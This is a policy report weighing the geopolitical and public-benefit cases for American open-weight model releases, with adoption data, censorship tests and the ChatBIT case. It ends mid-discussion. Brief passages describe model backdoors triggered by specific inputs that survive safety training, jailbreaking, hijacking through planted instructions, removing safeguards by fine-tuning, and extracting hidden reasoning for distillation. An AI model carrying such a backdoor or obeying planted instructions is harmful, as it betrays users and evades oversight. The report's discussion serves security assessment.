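# Should American labs release open-weight frontier models to counter China, or because openness spreads capability and avoids duplicated work?

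## What open-weight models are and how the dispute over releasing them arose

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone may download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers set during training. Companies in China, the United States and Europe publish such models, mostly at no charge. The most capable models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT, are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the owner's service. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems, and Chinese developers have since come to dominate open-weight AI. American companies are now under pressure to publish stronger open-weight models, partly to compete with the Chinese ones and partly for the benefits open models offer their users.

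### Weights and what a download allows

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The weights are the adjustable numbers inside the function, and they start out close to random. During training, the developer runs the function over an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more probable. Later stages of training reward good answers and completed tasks in much the same way. The final weights contain what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the product of a very resource-intensive process.

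*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives the size of Meta's model as 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. To run a model, a user also needs its architecture (the design that fixes how the weights combine) and a program to do the computation. Developers of open-weight models publish these too, so users can download a complete working copy.

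With a closed model, the customer sends text to the owner's computers through a website or an application programming interface (API, a channel for requests from other software) and gets an answer back. The owner sees the data, sets the price and can change or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it on a private machine without sending confidential material to anyone else, and can keep the same version for years. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task, such as following a company's own programming conventions. Researchers can examine the model's internal computations. The owner of a closed model decides whether customers may do any of these things.

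Fine-tuning works equally well for removing safeguards. Özcan and colleagues note that users can train away a model's refusals at little cost, and that well-meaning users sometimes weaken them by accident. The developer cannot recall copies that have been released. Axios reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the main argument of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, against open weights is that after release the developer can no longer revoke access, update the safeguards or prevent misuse. Supporters of open models want developers to give up this control so that no single company decides who may use the technology.

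A free download can still be expensive to run. At one byte per weight, Muse Spark Open would fill about 816 gigabytes of memory, and Meta demonstrated it on a desk using two Apple Mac Studios with up to 512 gigabytes each. In Lambert and Brand's *Open models recap*, Florian Brand of the AI company Prime Intellect says that Kimi K3 needs a full server of Nvidia's B300 chips just to load the weights. Many users therefore rent an open-weight model from a hosting company such as Together AI or Fireworks AI. To the user, this looks like using a closed model, except that several companies can host the same model, so a dissatisfied customer can run it elsewhere.

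### Open source, the training recipe and distillation

Politicians and journalists often call all of these models "open source". Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI*, uses "open source" and "open-weight" interchangeably. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines the term more strictly. Under version 1.0 of its definition for AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data it cannot legally share, but must still describe where that data came from and how it was selected, labeled and filtered.

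Most open-weight models fall short of this, sometimes because of their license. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models and writes about them, surveyed the licenses in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models* (2026). DeepSeek and OpenAI have used standard permissive licenses for their open models, which allow nearly anything. Meta's license for Muse Spark Open has an acceptable-use policy and requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to get a separate agreement. Restricting what a model can be used for is enough to disqualify it as open source, though Lambert notes that courts have tested few of these terms.

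Missing data and code are a common problem in open releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about data that the Open Source Initiative asks for. Some models are fully open, however, such as Olmo 3 from the nonprofit Ai2, and Nvidia publishes much, but not all, of the data behind its Nemotron models.

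These releases leave out most of the training recipe, which is the data, code, settings and experimental findings needed to produce a model. Nobody can tell from the finished weights which documents the developer filtered out, how the settings changed during training or which promising ideas failed. A company that downloads a model avoids the expense of training one and can use or fine-tune it at once, but to train a successor from scratch it has to work out its own recipe. Publishing the recipe would save other developers some of that work.

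Distillation avoids part of that expense. A developer asks a strong model, the "teacher", many questions, records its answers and trains another model, the "student", to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this to make smaller, faster versions of their own models. Distillation requires only the teacher's answers, which anyone with an account can collect from a closed model, even where the terms of service forbid using them to train a rival. Open weights make distillation easier because the student's developer can run the teacher privately, with no account for the owner to block.

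### From DeepSeek-R1 to the industry letter

Meta, an American company, was the leading developer for the first two years of the modern open-weight era. It published LLaMA in February 2023 and Llama 2 that July. These early models were far behind closed ones. On a composite of four tests, with the best result of the period set at 100, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts Llama 2 at 39.9 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo at 75.7. By December 2024 the gap on this kind of measure had nearly closed, when DeepSeek V3 came within about a point and a half of GPT-4o.

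DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before answering, followed in January 2025. It performed about as well as a closed model OpenAI had announced around the same time. In April Meta released Llama 4, which fell short of expectations. Between April and July, Alibaba released Qwen3, Moonshot released Kimi K2 and Zhipu released GLM-4.5, all with open weights. In August OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss.

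Parts of the US government were by then looking for ways to keep Chinese models out. *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (Axios, 2026) describes four attempts from 2025. The Commerce Department considered placing several Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would in effect have cut off American access without a license. It also circulated draft rules under its supply-chain powers. Security agencies weighed an official warning against Chinese models. The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four.

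Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and promised to release the weights on July 27. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than its rivals, as Just Security noted in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. On July 20, Axios reported that Kimi K3 had revived the push for restrictions, and that some officials who had blocked earlier attempts had since left.

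The administration spent that week trying to distinguish open models from Chinese ones. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief technology adviser, defended open-weight development and ordinary distillation, while officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model through covert, industrial-scale distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put sanctions and the Entity List "on the table", according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Chan thinks distillation can hardly be the whole explanation for Kimi K3, because the gap to the best American models had become too narrow.

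The Chinese government was also sending mixed signals. Xi Jinping had just publicly committed to open source as a strategy, but Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that his government was considering export restrictions that would cover Chinese open-weight models.

American companies disagreed about open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful ones, and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their competition. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other organizations published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, opposing early restrictions on open-weight models. By August 2, when Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) appeared, the letter had 235 signatories, and OpenAI had since joined them.

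The White House settled part of the question in early August. In its new framework for advanced AI, it asks companies to voluntarily submit closed models for government review before release, and states that nothing in the framework restricts open models once they are out. Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), described the policy on Chinese models as "far from resolved", with the Entity List and the other tools still available. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". His claim is more definite than the August reporting supports, and Mozilla had signed the July letter.

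### Who releases open weights in December 2026

The strongest open-weight model at the start of December was Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first overall and Amazon's Ergo first among American models. The main European developer is Mistral, of Paris, which announced Large 4 in mid-October and published the weights later that month (The Next Web, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

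American companies had been much further behind before the autumn. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that Nvidia's best open model scored 47.7 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while a Moonshot model older than Kimi K3 scored 53.9. In one week of October, Meta released Muse Spark Open and the startup Reflection announced its first model, Beam. Without those two models, Lambert wrote in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert judged that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models had roughly halved.

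| Developer | Country | Recent open-weight model | Release of weights | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 4, 2026 | Raschka |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | China | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Lambert |
| Amazon | United States | Ergo | December 1, 2026 | Raschka |
| Meta | United States | Muse Spark Open | October 15, 2026 | Meta |
| Nvidia | United States | Nemotron 3 Ultra | June 2026 | Tom's Hardware |
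| Mistral | France | Large 4 | October 2026 | The Next Web |

More Chinese developers have published competitive models than the table shows, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan. Other American developers include Google, with its Gemma series, and Thinking Machines, a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Raschka measures how far each open-weight model trails the frontier by counting the days between the appearance of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index and the release of the open model's weights. By this method, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

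The lag keeps growing until a better open model comes out, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open-weight model. Kimi scored 337 on the index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323 and had a lag of 177 days, about three months longer than Kimi's.

The method understates how far open models trail closed ones. As Raschka notes, closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Very large open models also take time to become useful after people download them. Lambert guessed in July that people might need an extra month before they could fine-tune and run Kimi K3 at scale.

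Most other estimates are somewhat longer. The research institute Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own capability index. The undated analysis *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and estimates a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One plausible reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, toward questions they have seen. If so, public tests understate how far open models lag. The analysis also finds that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, whereas in Raschka's data R1 was further behind than either of the recent Kimi models. Any estimate of the gap depends heavily on the choice of tests.

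The gap between open-weight and closed models also depends on the kind of work. In Mozilla's comparison, which relies mostly on developers' own test results, Kimi K3 led on building website interfaces and came within half a point of OpenAI's Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. Anthropic's Fable 5 led by 92 Elo points on professional knowledge work, which means winning about 63% of direct comparisons under the usual Elo formula. In cybersecurity, open-weight models lag by six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

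These lags matter to a decision about release because they determine which substitutes are available. A substitute is another model or route that offers a comparable capability if a given model is withheld. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what substitutes already make possible. An American lab that published a model at Ergo's general level in December would be releasing it when Kimi K3.1 Pro was already available. If Anthropic published the weights of Fable 5.2, it would be offering a capability that no downloadable model yet provides.

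### The two cases for release

Proponents of the geopolitical case argue that American labs should release strong open-weight models to keep China from becoming the default supplier. Otherwise, they say, companies and governments around the world will build on Chinese models, and China will gain influence over the technology that others depend on.

The public-benefit case for open weights would be the same even if China had no AI industry. Open weights speed up diffusion, the spread of a technology into use across firms, institutions and countries, because people can run and adapt a model without its owner's permission. They also reduce duplicated work, in which several developers spend money to learn or build what one of them already has.

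## The geopolitical case: from foreign downloads to Chinese influence

The geopolitical case depends on four claims: that developers around the world have adopted Chinese open models on a large scale; that building on these models makes people dependent on China; that this dependence gives China influence over technical standards, political values or security; and that a strong American open model would win many of the users away. If any of these claims fails, an American release would do little to limit Chinese influence. The evidence is strong for the first claim but much weaker for the other three.

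### Who makes the argument

The argument predates DeepSeek-R1. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. In response, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called for a bill that could have stopped American developers from releasing weights. CNAS's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), a commentary from a Washington think tank, replied that policymakers should instead ask whether the world ought to rely on American AI or on China's increasingly capable open models.

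Nathan Lambert set out a much more detailed version of this argument in August 2025 in Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models*, the founding statement of the ATOM Project. Lambert argued that the United States came to lead AI by sharing its research, as Google did with the Transformer, the design behind all the leading language models. American companies had since become more secretive, while Chinese companies had started sharing. Lambert expected American researchers and businesses to drift toward Chinese models, and China to gain the attention and soft power that come from supplying a technology others build on. By Lambert's count, at least five Chinese labs had open models as good as the best American one or better, while the United States relied almost entirely on Meta. The project's goal was for at least one American lab to work on open models with 10,000 or more leading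 AI chips.

Parts of this argument concern public benefit and don't depend on evidence about Chinese influence. Lambert also wrote that AI will improve fastest when the most people can work on it, and wanted developers to publish their data and code along with the weights.

The White House had taken a similar position a month earlier in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for leading open models founded on American values because they could become global standards in business and academic research. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford study of Chinese open models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) think that DeepSeek's success probably did much to make American policymakers accept the risks of open weights, although some of the change was already under way. China's own action plan also promotes open models. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial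 Intelligence Competition* treats open models as a source of soft power for both countries.

OpenAI has offered help to countries that would prefer to build on "democratic AI rails", and the venture capital firm a16z supports American open models as a counterweight to China's. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, published in Just Security, argues that most governments, universities and startups will never be able to afford a frontier model of their own, so they will adapt open ones to their languages and laws. On this view, the country that supplies those models will collect the profits and have a lasting say over security and standards.

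R Street (2025), a think tank that favors free markets, called the Chinese releases "a calculated move" to embed China's technology and values in the world's digital infrastructure. The Chinese government encourages open models, but the companies also have ordinary reasons for publishing them. Meinhardt and colleagues describe labs that want to gain credibility among researchers and attract many users to whom they can later sell other services. The government has mostly supported the labs by creating favorable conditions, and DeepSeek seems to have had little or no direct state help before it became famous.

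### Chinese models' share of downloads and use

Most figures on adoption come from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing and downloading open models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading language models there and assigned each to a region by its developer's headquarters. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total. The report also counted derivatives, the fine-tuned or otherwise adapted versions that users publish. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026.

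China's share is much smaller if the total includes everything on the site. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of all Hugging Face downloads in the year to August 2025 and American developers for 15.8%. Many of the other downloads are of models from individuals or scattered groups with no clear nationality, which Hugging Face (2026) says make up about half of all downloads. Hugging Face also says that Chinese models had 41% of the past year's downloads, but that figure probably leaves out most of these models, since otherwise very little would remain for the United States.

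Data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from software to many open and closed models, give a better idea of how much people use the models. OpenRouter counts the tokens (words or word fragments) that each model processes. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives a total of 172 trillion tokens for October 5–11, 2026. Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion of these and American models 19 trillion, and the report doesn't assign the remaining 66 trillion to any country. The five most-used models, all Chinese, processed 81.8 trillion, so the national figures seem to cover only models near the top of the ranking.

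| Measure | Period | Chinese share | American share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Downloads of about 1,500 leading language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% | Lambert and Brand |
| All downloads on Hugging Face | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17% | 16% | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| New derivatives of leading language models | February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | Lambert and Brand |
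| Tokens on OpenRouter | October 5–11, 2026 | at least 50% | at least 11% | Chu |

The Chinese share on OpenRouter swings widely from week to week. Figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* imply a share of 48% for the second week of September. Chu's growth rates imply a jump from about 35% to 50% in the October week shown in the table. Figures in Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* imply a fall from about 61% to 53% in the week ending November 22. Some of this movement may only reflect models entering or leaving the top of the ranking. OpenRouter does not handle requests sent straight to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, so none of these numbers is China's share of total AI use.

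Download counts have a different weakness, because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that copies a model once and serves a million customers with it adds one. Lambert and Brand acknowledge this, but find that their other measures of use show the same trends. The distortion is largest for small models. Models with fewer than ten billion weights accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads they tracked, and in February 2026 six small Qwen models had as many downloads as all models from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax combined.

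The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) summarizes an August 2026 analysis by Hugging Face that covers every type of model. It reports that models with under a billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, account for 83% of all-time downloads, and that none of the 25 most downloaded models was released in 2026. The same month, *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026) reported that, by Hugging Face's count, Qwen had 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. That is three times what Lambert and Brand had counted for Qwen over more than two years, so either the two counts cover different models or downloads had jumped. Neither count shows that many people rely on a Chinese frontier model such as Kimi K3.

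Still, Chinese models' share of downloads, derivatives and tokens is far larger than at the end of 2024, and some adopters are important. Singapore's national AI program chose Qwen3 as the base for its flagship language model. Just Security reported in August that two popular programming tools, Cursor and Windsurf, had integrated models from Zhipu.

### What a user of Chinese models depends on

A company that has downloaded Qwen and runs it on its own machines can keep using it even if relations with China collapse, because nobody in Beijing can switch it off.

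Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* accepts this point but argues that Western companies depend on Chinese labs for the next upgrade. If those labs stopped publishing their strongest models, existing Western products would keep working but would gradually fall behind. Startups count on each new Qwen or Kimi model as a better base for fine-tuning and as a teacher for distillation. Thinking Machines, for instance, did the main training of its Inkling model independently but began fine-tuning it with text generated by Kimi K2.5.

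The Chinese government is now seeking more control over those upgrades. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the commerce ministry's October 16 draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. Already public technology would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the rules target the top-ranked models. Public consultation ran until November 15, but exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately.

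The draft does not restrict foreigners who use Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. If Beijing enforced the rules strictly, foreign users could lose access to new weights but still use the same models on Chinese servers. The developer could then cut them off or read their data, which it can't do when users run downloaded weights on their own hardware.

So far the controls have not stopped any prominent release. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration by October 22, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4. Observers disagree about what comes next. Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) argues that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain free to download. Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) points out that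 Xi Jinping's July speech endorsed openness and then, in the next point, security and control. Webster thinks the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them.

If the supply did stop, the damage would depend on the available substitutes. In early December, a company could have moved from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Amazon's Ergo and lost about three months of progress, plus the cost of repeating its fine-tuning and testing. The loss would have been larger in September, before the recent American releases.

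Many users also seem to switch models readily. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of tokens among the most-used open models on OpenRouter fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's fell from 76% in June 2025 to 31% the following January, when a model Xiaomi had released only in December had 27%. People who fine-tune models are slower to switch. Llama and Google's Gemma each kept about a tenth of new derivatives through early 2026, even though their developers had released little in the past year.

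*Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that wide adoption creates a feedback loop, leading to improvements that attract more users. Some such advantage probably exists, but it did not keep Meta ahead. Meta's Llama was the most popular base for new derivatives in the second half of 2024, but a year later Qwen had overtaken it in both derivatives and downloads.

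American labs' own rules contribute to the shortage of teacher models. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs, so a startup that wants a strong teacher and a clear legal position often ends up using a Chinese model. Sequoia Capital suggests that the American labs sell training rights to approved companies in the United States and allied countries, perhaps with a delay and without the most sensitive biological and cyber capabilities. If that worked, it would reduce this form of dependence on Chinese models without any new open-weight release.

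Some customers depend on China for more than the model. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) compares the Chinese approach of giving the weights away and selling the technology around them to Huawei's telecom business. Meinhardt and colleagues note that Huawei already markets DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa. Huawei could cut off a ministry that rents its servers, even though the weights are free, and the ministry would face the same risk if it ran an American model on the same servers.

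### Standards and political values

The claim about standards is difficult to test because its proponents rarely name a standard. The August Just Security essay on technological power says that the world is increasingly building the standards and architecture of AI on Chinese models, but concedes that downloads do not necessarily turn into products or revenue. A popular model can shape habits. Lambert observed in 2025 that researchers were using Qwen models for most of their work on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a training method in which a program checks the model's answers. That makes Qwen prominent, but nobody has convincingly explained how its prominence would turn into power over the researchers.

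Llama's history gives reason to doubt that foreign downloads bring lasting influence. Meinhardt and colleagues note that many Chinese labs first built their models on Llama and its architecture. Those labs soon had competitive designs of their own, and Meta's early position gave the United States no visible influence over them. China is also pursuing influence through diplomacy. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Xi offered to work with African, Latin American and Southeast Asian countries through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers see as a rival to American-led efforts. Free models probably make that offer more attractive, but China could make it without them.

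The evidence on political values is better, because testers can ask a model about Taiwan or Tiananmen and score the answers. Chinese law restricts what models sold in China may say, and the restrictions affect training. The main tests come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*.

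In a later CAISI test, Kimi K2 Thinking's censorship varied with the language of the question. NIST reported that the model's answers in Chinese agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points, compared with 7% in English, and that it showed minimal censorship in Spanish and Arabic. The geopolitical case is largely about users outside China, and on this evidence a student in Mexico who asks Kimi about Chinese history in Spanish would meet little of the party line.

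CAISI may no longer be publishing such results. In an August letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing them just as Chinese models were improving. NIST's stated scope for CAISI's July report on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 covers capabilities, security and safeguards but doesn't mention censorship. The figures for DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking are about a year old, and newer models could be better or worse.

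Users can also change a downloaded model's answers. Meinhardt and colleagues cite several investigations that found the censorship fairly easy to remove, and say that it does not deter many business users. A company that uses Qwen to sort invoices has little reason to care about the model's answers on Taiwan. The risk is greater for a school or news service that offers an unmodified model to the public, particularly in Chinese.

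### Security flaws and hidden backdoors

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reports that DeepSeek's models were much more vulnerable than American ones to jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around the model's refusals, and to hijacking, in which instructions planted in a web page or document take over an AI agent. GLM-5.2's security results were mixed. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* reports that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits.

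These are reasons to be careful with the models, but they are weak evidence of Chinese influence, because a criminal in any country can exploit a model that is easy to hijack. Beijing gains no special advantage from the flaw unless it knows of weaknesses that others don't know about.

Data privacy is a more direct concern, though mainly for people who use DeepSeek or Qwen through the developer's own app or API. The company then controls their data, and the Chinese government may be able to obtain it. An American open model would protect these users only if they switched to it.

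Just Security reports that CrowdStrike, a security company, found DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when the prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This does not establish sabotage, because training a model to avoid certain subjects might also make it behave erratically when they come up, even in a programming task. Either way, a developer working for a Tibetan charity, for example, could get less secure code.

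The most serious fear is of a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. A model might write sound code for years and then insert a flaw when it sees the name of a certain defense contractor. Meinhardt and colleagues know of no verified case of a deliberate backdoor in an advanced AI system. Sequoia Capital doesn't accuse any Chinese model of having one, but points out that even with the weights, no one can prove that a backdoor is absent. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger, and experiments have shown that planted behavior can survive fine-tuning and safety training.

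Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that security claims of this kind have little or no evidence behind them. That is fair about deliberate sabotage, though the CAISI and CrowdStrike tests found measurable weaknesses. An unproven backdoor is a modest risk for most businesses, but a defense ministry or a power company has reason to avoid it altogether, and can use an American or European model, open or closed. The needs of such buyers justify having some trustworthy model that runs on private machines, which is a much smaller requirement than open-weight frontier models.

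### How many users an American model would win from Chinese ones

Brookings expects that users would widely adopt American open models if these were at least as good as Chinese ones. Download data offer some support for this. Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as its benchmark a week after release and 20 times as many after six months. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 19 times as many after two weeks and 11 times as many after two months. In May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, while the most popular Chinese model in its size class had 4.4 million.

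This proves that American models can be popular, but not that they replace Chinese ones. Chinese developers had few widely used models in that size class, so many people who downloaded gpt-oss-120b may have wanted something that no Chinese lab offered. China's lead in total downloads also kept growing after OpenAI's release, from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026. It might have grown faster without gpt-oss, but we can't tell from the totals. A hosting company could learn more by checking which models its customers used before they switched to gpt-oss.

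Small Qwen models account for much of China's lead in downloads, which further weakens the argument, because a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights can't replace one that runs on a laptop. An American lab that mainly wanted to reduce China's download share would do better to publish good small models. The ATOM Project does ask for a full range of sizes. Among the largest models, performance probably matters more, since Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption.

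Suppose a new American open model gains 100 users. Without it, 40 of them would have used a Chinese open model and 60 would have paid for an American service such as Claude. Only the 40 count toward the geopolitical case for the release, because moving the other 60 from one American product to another does not reduce Chinese influence.

In the public-benefit case, the benefit is what all 100 users gain over what they would otherwise have used. Suppose each of the 60 saves $1,000 a year by leaving the paid service, after the cost of running the new model. The other 40 already had a free model, so suppose they gain only $100 each a year because the new one suits their work slightly better. The total is $64,000 a year, of which $60,000 goes to the 60 users who are left out of the geopolitical case. A full account would subtract what the American service loses when those 60 customers leave, a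 loss that also bears on who will pay for such models.

Even the figure of 40 may overstate the benefit. Suppose that 30 would have run the Chinese weights on their own machines and the other ten would have used the developer's service in China. Only those ten would have sent their data to China or risked losing access overnight. The 30 would have depended on China for future upgrades and faced any censorship they did not remove, along with a small chance of a backdoor. The geopolitical benefit is the number of users won from Chinese models multiplied by the average harm each avoids. Download statistics can help estimate the number of users won, though they cannot establish it, and they contain almost no information about the harm avoided.

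The result also depends on how good the American model is. If it were clearly worse than the current Kimi, perhaps only five of the 40 would switch, and the geopolitical benefit would fall by seven-eighths. The 60 might still find it good enough to replace a service they were paying for, and most of the $64,000 would then remain.

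## How open release can strengthen China

Chinese companies and state bodies can download an American open-weight model as easily as the foreign users whom supporters of release want to win over. Concern about China can therefore be a reason against release. The strength of that reason depends on what the model gives Chinese developers that they could not already get from Chinese models or closed American ones.

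### What a Chinese developer can do with American weights

The simplest way for a Chinese organization to benefit from an open-weight American model is to run it. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company does not sell access to Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it bans accounts that get around the rule. A developer can't cut off a user who has downloaded a model and runs it on their own chips. The user still needs those chips, which American export controls restrict, but a military research team needs far fewer than a company with millions of customers. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a May 2025 request from a People's Liberation Army (PLA) laboratory for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips. Together, those chips have about 1,280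 gigabytes of memory, enough to load Meta's Muse Spark Open at one byte per weight.

A developer can also fine-tune the model for a purpose its maker forbids. The maker has already done the general training, so the developer needs only examples from the new field and modest computing power.

Engineers can study a published model to improve their own, as several Chinese labs did with Llama's architecture. A model's weights and architecture reveal little about how it was trained, so a rival would learn much more from a release like Olmo 3, which includes the training data and code, than from one that provides only the weights.

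Finally, a developer can use an open model as a teacher for distillation without the controls that owners of closed models impose, such as hiding the teacher's reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tests the value of that reasoning by fine-tuning a Llama model with three billion weights on the outputs of three closed models. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student scored under 1% before fine-tuning. Training on questions and final answers raised the score to 3%, while training on the teachers' worked solutions raised it to between 52% and 55%. On MATH, which is harder, worked solutions gave 12% to 16%, compared with 11% for final answers. Results from such a small student are weak evidence of how much Kimi would gain, but they explain why closed labs hide the reasoning and why distillers try to extract it.

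Anthropic also looks for suspicious patterns in its traffic and checks the accounts that distillers most often abuse. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October the company stopped letting users edit the conversation history, which had helped them extract reasoning. None of these defenses works on a downloaded model. Anyone with the weights can also see the probability the model assigns to every possible next word, which allows an older and more exact form of distillation that closed services don't support.

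### ChatBIT and the ENFORCE Act

The Llama case that alarmed Congress in November 2024 involved fine-tuning. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. The team adapted a Llama model with 13 billion weights into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering questions to support operational decisions. They reported that ChatBIT beat some models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this or whether anyone was using the tool. In a separate paper, two researchers at a state-owned aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for airborne electronic warfare.

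Meta's license prohibited military use, and Meta had little means of enforcing it. The company called the role of a single outdated model "irrelevant" beside China's own investment in AI, as Fortune (2024) reported. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, pointed out that the researchers had used only 100,000 military dialogue records and doubted that these added much capability. Meta had an obvious interest in playing the case down, but a Just Security commentary, *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, also described the model as ancient by the standards of AI and noted that China already had domestic models as good as those American developers were releasing. (Accounts differ on whether the base was Llama 1 or Llama 2. Both date from 2023.)

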